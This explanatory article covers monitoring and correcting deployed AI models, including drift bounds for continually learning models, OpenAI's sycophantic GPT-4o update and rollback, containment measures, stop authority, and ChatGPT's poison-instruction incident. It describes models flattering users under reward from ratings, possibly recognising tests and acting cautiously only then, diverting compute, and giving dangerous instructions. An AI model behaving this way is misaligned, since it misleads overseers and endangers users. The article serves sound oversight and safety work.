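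The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users, many of them honest programmers, object when it refuses requests. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may start refusing less often, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

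These cases are hypothetical, and the article doesn't measure how quickly such changes would happen. The article, published in January 2026, also says that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models. But customers want an assistant that remembers corrections and learns their way of working, so companies have a commercial reason to build one.

One proposed remedy is a *drift bound*, a limit on how much a model may change from the version that testers evaluated before they must evaluate it again. Suppose a model complied with 1% of one kind of harmful request at release. Each week, testers send 1,000 new requests of this kind and order a full evaluation if the model complies with more than 20. If the rate hasn't changed, this will cause a false alarm less than once in 500 weeks. If the rate has doubled to 2%, the testers have a 44% chance of noticing in any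 one week and about a 90% chance within four weeks.

A model that keeps learning after release could train on the tests, and might learn to pass them without becoming safer. Testers can avoid this by saving a copy of the model each week and testing it with learning switched off. This wouldn't help if the model had already learned elsewhere to recognise tests. It would also become expensive if each customer had a separate version that learned from their work, because testers could infer little about one version from the results of another.

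The article also suggests keeping logs of what the model learned and storing safety behaviour in a part of the model that doesn't change. Researchers might eventually be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update, which could reveal damage before the model's replies get worse, but current methods for studying these mechanisms assume a fixed model. For now, saved copies would be the most practical safeguard, because they also give the developer an earlier version to return to.

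## Correcting a problem and reporting it

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company noticed the fault and restored the earlier version within about five days, then published an account of what had gone wrong.

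### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its updates partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies, the training software scores them for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety, and the model learns to write more replies like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that several changes that had each looked like an improvement had together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

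For example, suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of the main score | Weight of users' ratings | Total for the honest reply | Total for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the first pair of weights, training favours honesty, and with the second it favours flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

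Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured flattery. The user trial couldn't make up for this, because it relied on users' approval, which had also skewed the training. A trial with ten times as many people would probably have been just as misleading.

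OpenAI relied on these favourable figures despite the doubts of some of its expert testers. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Over the weekend, staff monitored the model's use and read users' feedback, and by Sunday they knew it was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI says it intended the new instructions to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it published no measurements of their effect.

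Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

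Letting testers' impressions block a release is the most important of these changes, and probably the hardest to keep to. Testers will sometimes be wrong, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to assume they are wrong. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by recording each objection, who overruled it and why.

### What reporters found later

OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy before its release. The reporters' New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

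Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal objection. In that case, OpenAI had no way to turn staff's informal concerns into a decision. It also had no test for sycophancy, though it could have built one much earlier, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The investigation also found that users in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day when they had the new version. By April 2025, the company was treating the rate at which users returned as an important measure of success. That rate alone doesn't show whether people return because the chatbot is useful or because it flatters them.

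Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a late-March update that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI received some warnings before the April update. In March, Altman and other executives got a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for self-harm or psychological distress, so OpenAI couldn't tell how common such conversations were.

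An earlier warning came in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

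The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it can't explain all of these cases. They show that OpenAI had a more serious problem than the update it reversed that week, but not how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis.

Users complained about the flattery immediately and in public, and OpenAI acted within days, but its response to the distress took months. In August, it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and an October update improved its replies to people in distress. By then OpenAI was also searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Psychiatrists who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o judged GPT-5 safer, though one of them said it still missed harmful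 patterns that developed over a long conversation.

This correction also had a drawback, because some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality. A monitoring team should therefore expect pressure to undo a correction and keep measuring the original fault after fixing it.

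### What a developer can do

To correct GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI gave it new instructions and restored an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues list many other measures, from placing limits on a single user to destroying a model. The table compares the main options. Its speeds are rough estimates, except for the day it took to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

| Measure | Speed | Cost | Possible side effects |
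|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model's instructions | Hours | Low | The fault may only become rarer, and other replies may change |
| Filter the replies | Immediate if the filter exists, otherwise days or weeks | Extra computing for each reply | The filter blocks some honest requests and misses some harmful ones |
| Ban an account | Minutes | Staff time to check the evidence | Honest users may lose access, and offenders can open another account |
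| Limit the number of requests, or switch off a tool | Hours | A slower or less useful service | Everyone loses something, including people who did nothing wrong |
| Restrict access to approved customers | Hours, if the list is ready | Lost revenue | Attackers may take over an approved account |
| Restore an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Loss of recent improvements | The earlier version's faults return |
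| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Staff, computing and new tests | Training may create new faults |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Lost revenue, and products that stop working | People who depend on those products may come to harm |

These measures work best together. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish *containment*, which limits the immediate damage, from *remediation*, which removes the cause. For example, if someone uses a model to design a dangerous virus, the developer can close their account at once and then work on stopping the model from helping anyone else. Closing the account can't retrieve information the person has already received or passed on.

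The choice also depends on the kind of harm. A limit on requests would slow a spam campaign that needs thousands of messages, but it would do little to stop a poisoner who needs only one useful answer. To stop the poisoner, the developer needs a filter that acts before the reply reaches the user. New instructions made sense as a temporary remedy for flattery because the fault affected ordinary conversations, but they are much weaker protection against someone who deliberately looks for wording that gets around them.

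Filters can also make a model worse for people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that its models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest lists of approved users, which would let a hospital laboratory keep using an ability that the company has removed from the public version. But someone has to check the applicants, and a small laboratory may find it harder than a famous one to get approval.

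A model is easiest to withdraw when few people depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed Galactica after three days, before either had become part of many other products. Anthropic later suspended two models that were more widely useful. According to Antena 3's *WSJ*, the US Commerce Department had restricted their use abroad, and Anthropic chose to end all access to them. The department lifted its restrictions after Anthropic said it had removed the methods people used to get around the models' safeguards. This suggests that a company can withdraw and restore an advanced model, though Anthropic did so under government pressure.

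Customers can prepare for a withdrawal by arranging a *fallback*, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. An emergency service might keep enough trained staff to answer calls without the model. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require such plans where an interruption could endanger people. They also warn developers about contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime, since a company could restore a dangerous model early to meet the guarantee. An exception for safety problems would avoid this.

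### Who can stop a model

Some corrections have to be automatic, because a person can't review a dangerous reply before the user reads it. But an automatic rule covers only the problems its designers expected, so staff also need the authority to act without a rule.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate both with an imagined model that diverts computing power from other users. About 15% of its replies are unrelated to the customer's request, but people see only a tenth of these, and other programs receive the rest. If people complain about every unrelated reply they see and about nothing else, complaints will amount to 1.5% of all replies. A rule that stops the model when complaints reach 3% would take effect only after the fault had doubled to 30% of replies. A developer whose model serves many programs therefore needs a way for those programs to report errors too.

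In this scenario, the rule first cuts off most customers, but the approved ones keep getting irrelevant replies. The head of the security team then shuts down the whole model at five in the morning while the chief executive is asleep, as the company's written plan allows. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

Toyota gives even more people the power to stop work. Any worker on its production line can call for a halt by pulling the *Andon cord*, and Amazon has adopted the idea for customer service staff who hear about defective products. An AI company could similarly let any member of its monitoring team pause a test or an update. This would cause some unnecessary pauses, but a short pause in an update usually does much less harm than a delay in stopping a dangerous model.

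Restarting a model calls for more caution. O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing the repair extensively, ideally with outside auditors, and setting an extremely high standard for restarting any model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. They point to vaccine trials, in which the company pauses the trial after a worrying illness, an independent board investigates, and regulators review the board's advice. They admit this can be cumbersome. AstraZeneca, for example, needed regulators in five countries to approve continuing one of its trials.

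### Customers and other developers

People who use a model need to know about a problem early enough to protect themselves. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to contact customers in order of risk, starting with those whose products affect safety, such as a mental health service, and then other businesses. For individual subscribers, an email and a public notice may be enough.

The notice should also explain what to do about replies people have already received. When OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o, new conversations improved, but the change did not help anyone who had already trusted its praise of a bad business plan. A developer could tell users when the fault began and ended, and which kinds of replies to check again.

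Other developers may need a warning because their models can have the same weakness. Security researchers already warn affected companies about a flaw before publishing it, a practice called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. AI developers could do the same with a prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the companies sharing such information are often competitors. They may need regulation or some other outside incentive to cooperate.

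### Dangerous requests that the authorities didn't hear about

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and that it had answered some of them in detail. OpenAI had found the problem and acted on it without telling the authorities. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July.

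OpenAI had known this could happen. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the company had rated GPT-5 high-risk because it might help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding troubling replies after release, and some described the instructions as simple enough for a high school biology student. OpenAI nevertheless lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.

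OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the cases to the authorities. It says it tells the police when it identifies "an imminent and credible risk of harm", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. One case reported by Antena 3 is hard to reconcile with that policy. A user received detailed instructions for making ricin, a deadly poison, and then said he intended to kill his parents. OpenAI suspended his account without informing the police.

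These details come from unnamed people, through a newspaper and other outlets' summaries of its reporting, and OpenAI may have had reasons to think the threat wasn't credible. Most of the requests concerned poisons rather than biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that the investigation doesn't fully explain how the requests were detected, though it strongly implies that they came from real users, not testers. Scientists and defence experts later checked the replies and, according to Antena 3, found some lethally accurate. It is still unclear whether the replies gave anyone a meaningful advantage over books and websites.

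A company shouldn't report everyone who asks about poison, since novelists, students and worried parents ask about it too. Suppose a company flags 500 people and five of them plan to hurt somebody. Reporting all 500 exposes 495 people to a police inquiry for asking a question, but reporting nobody leaves the possible victims of the other five without a warning. A stated plan to kill particular people is a much better reason to call the police than a question about chemistry, and a company can write that distinction into its rules.

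However, a developer can report a fault in a model without identifying any users. OpenAI could have told a regulator that GPT-5 was giving dangerous instructions, how often this happened and what the company was doing about it. Other developers could have used that information too, since IBTimes UK reports that people had sent similar requests to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

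OpenAI has chosen to publish such information before. One of its reports on misuse described how it banned accounts that appeared to be designing tools for large-scale monitoring of social media. But because OpenAI chooses the cases, it can publish those that show bad behavior by foreign governments and leave out problems with its own model.

Public records of AI incidents can't fill this gap if they depend on the news. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, is dated 26 July, the day after the newspaper's investigation. Someone who had searched for this incident a week earlier would probably have concluded that nothing had happened. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the database warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view.

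### Legal duties to report

Several outlets noted that OpenAI had no legal duty to report these requests, referring to US federal law. According to Antena 3, no federal statute or executive order required AI companies to report users who asked for such instructions. DonanımHaber, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes two bills introduced in Congress that summer. One would give developers of advanced models seven days to report to the Commerce Department safety incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. The other would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or stop an AI system it considered a serious threat to national security, with fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that disobeyed.

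State laws may require a developer to report an incident even when no federal law does. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both regulate developers of the most advanced models, and the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the EU AI Act requires companies to report certain measurements after release (Article 72) and document serious incidents (Article 73). These articles concern systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The EU has since postponed the Act's main requirements for such systems until at least December 2027. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and a code of practice describes how their developers can comply.

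Before an incident, a developer should work out which events each law requires it to report, who should receive the report and when the time limit starts. It should also work out whether it must report a dangerous reply that nobody is known to have used. A law that covers only actual injuries may not cover a case like GPT-5's instructions for making poison.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. In the Hugging Face case, a seven-day deadline counted from the security tool's alert of 27 June 2026 would have expired on 4 July, before the break-in. If the seven days had been counted from when OpenAI's staff understood what their agents were doing, the report could have come after the damage. But a duty to report every alert would send officials too many false alarms. A reasonable compromise would be to start the deadline after a trained person has had a fixed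 time, perhaps a day, to examine the alert.

### What monitoring teams lack

Even a willing company may struggle to write a useful report. For their NIST report, Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Their report is a guide to what makes monitoring difficult, but they quote participants anonymously and don't estimate how many companies have each problem.

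Participants often didn't know what to measure or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Some wanted a *baseline* (a record of how the system performed at the start) and a threshold at which a change would require action. Without a baseline, a company that finds a fault in 1% of replies can't tell whether an update caused the fault or it was always there.

Participants were also unsure where to send a report. Companies have established ways to handle a flaw that lets someone steal data, but one participant said it was still unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour. People disagree about what an "AI incident" is, and existing databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. Two databases can therefore give different totals for the same month, even if each has applied its criteria correctly.

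Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how an incident reporting system could capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be impossible to see in any one of them. For example, a chatbot might make each user slightly more dependent on it. There might be no single experience serious enough to report, but a study that compared many users over time could find the change.

Reliable user reports are hard to get because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, and those who answer may be mostly unhappy. OpenAI had nearly the opposite problem with GPT-4o, since the ratings it used in training rewarded replies that pleased people. A monitoring team can get more reliable reports by asking a random sample of users a few specific questions, following up with those who don't answer, and comparing the answers with the conversations of users who consent.

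Participants also said that close monitoring can be expensive, especially for agents that work for a long time, and that qualified people are hard to hire. Companies have weak incentives to report incidents, because a public report may damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits while a less open competitor avoids both. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes this work, lists some basic open questions, including how often to monitor and whether that should depend on the risk.

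### Whether governments should collect usage data

Incident reports cover things that have gone wrong, but officials may also want to know how people ordinarily use AI. Stein and colleagues propose that governments ask companies for some of the figures they already hold, such as how much each industry uses their AI and how many accounts they have closed. Officials could combine these with employment statistics or surveys of people affected by AI.

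Governments could start with voluntary requests. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies. The British and American governments had agreements with leading developers to test models before release, and they could extend these to cover use after release. Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up and easy to change. But companies with more to hide may share less, so the figures could make the industry look safer than it is.

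A law can make companies provide information. Stein and colleagues' model is Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the statistics office require businesses to provide particular data. A government could also exempt small companies, as the EU does by applying some of its online platform rules only to platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU. However, a small company can have a dangerous product, so a size limit suits statistics on ordinary use better than reports of serious incidents.

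A serious objection to this plan is that the figures could help competitors and details of misuse could teach criminals which methods work. Stein and colleagues reply that publishing a limited amount could encourage useful competition. They also warn that in other industries where governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. An agency could reduce the problem by receiving detailed figures in confidence and publishing industry-wide totals some months later.

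Most of the proposed figures are totals, which reveal little about any one person. Conversation logs are far more sensitive, even though Stein and colleagues would collect them only with the user's consent and with names removed. For most questions, an agency could ask the company to run the analysis and send only the results, with an independent auditor checking how it was done.

Someone would have to pay that auditor and the officials who analyse the figures. If companies pay for the monitoring themselves, it may be poor unless the rules reward good work. Independent researchers need money and access. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that many US federal agencies lack the staff and skills to oversee algorithms, so a government could easily collect more data than it can use. Stein and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with a few figures, checking whether they are useful, and then deciding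 what else to request.

Evidence from other industries on investigating and reporting incidents is encouraging but mixed. Investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. In healthcare, incident reporting works best when each report leads to a standard corrective action. A country that copied only the reporting forms might therefore gain little.

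Officials would also have to account for differences in how well companies detect misuse. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users trying to commit fraud, and one catches 800 and closes their accounts while the other catches 100. If a regulator compares only the number of closed accounts, the more careful company will seem to have eight times as much fraud. The regulator could correct for this by having testers pose as fraudsters on both services and recording what share each company catches. If the first company caught 80% of the testers and the second caught 10%, dividing the closed accounts by these rates would give about 1,000 fraudsters for each.
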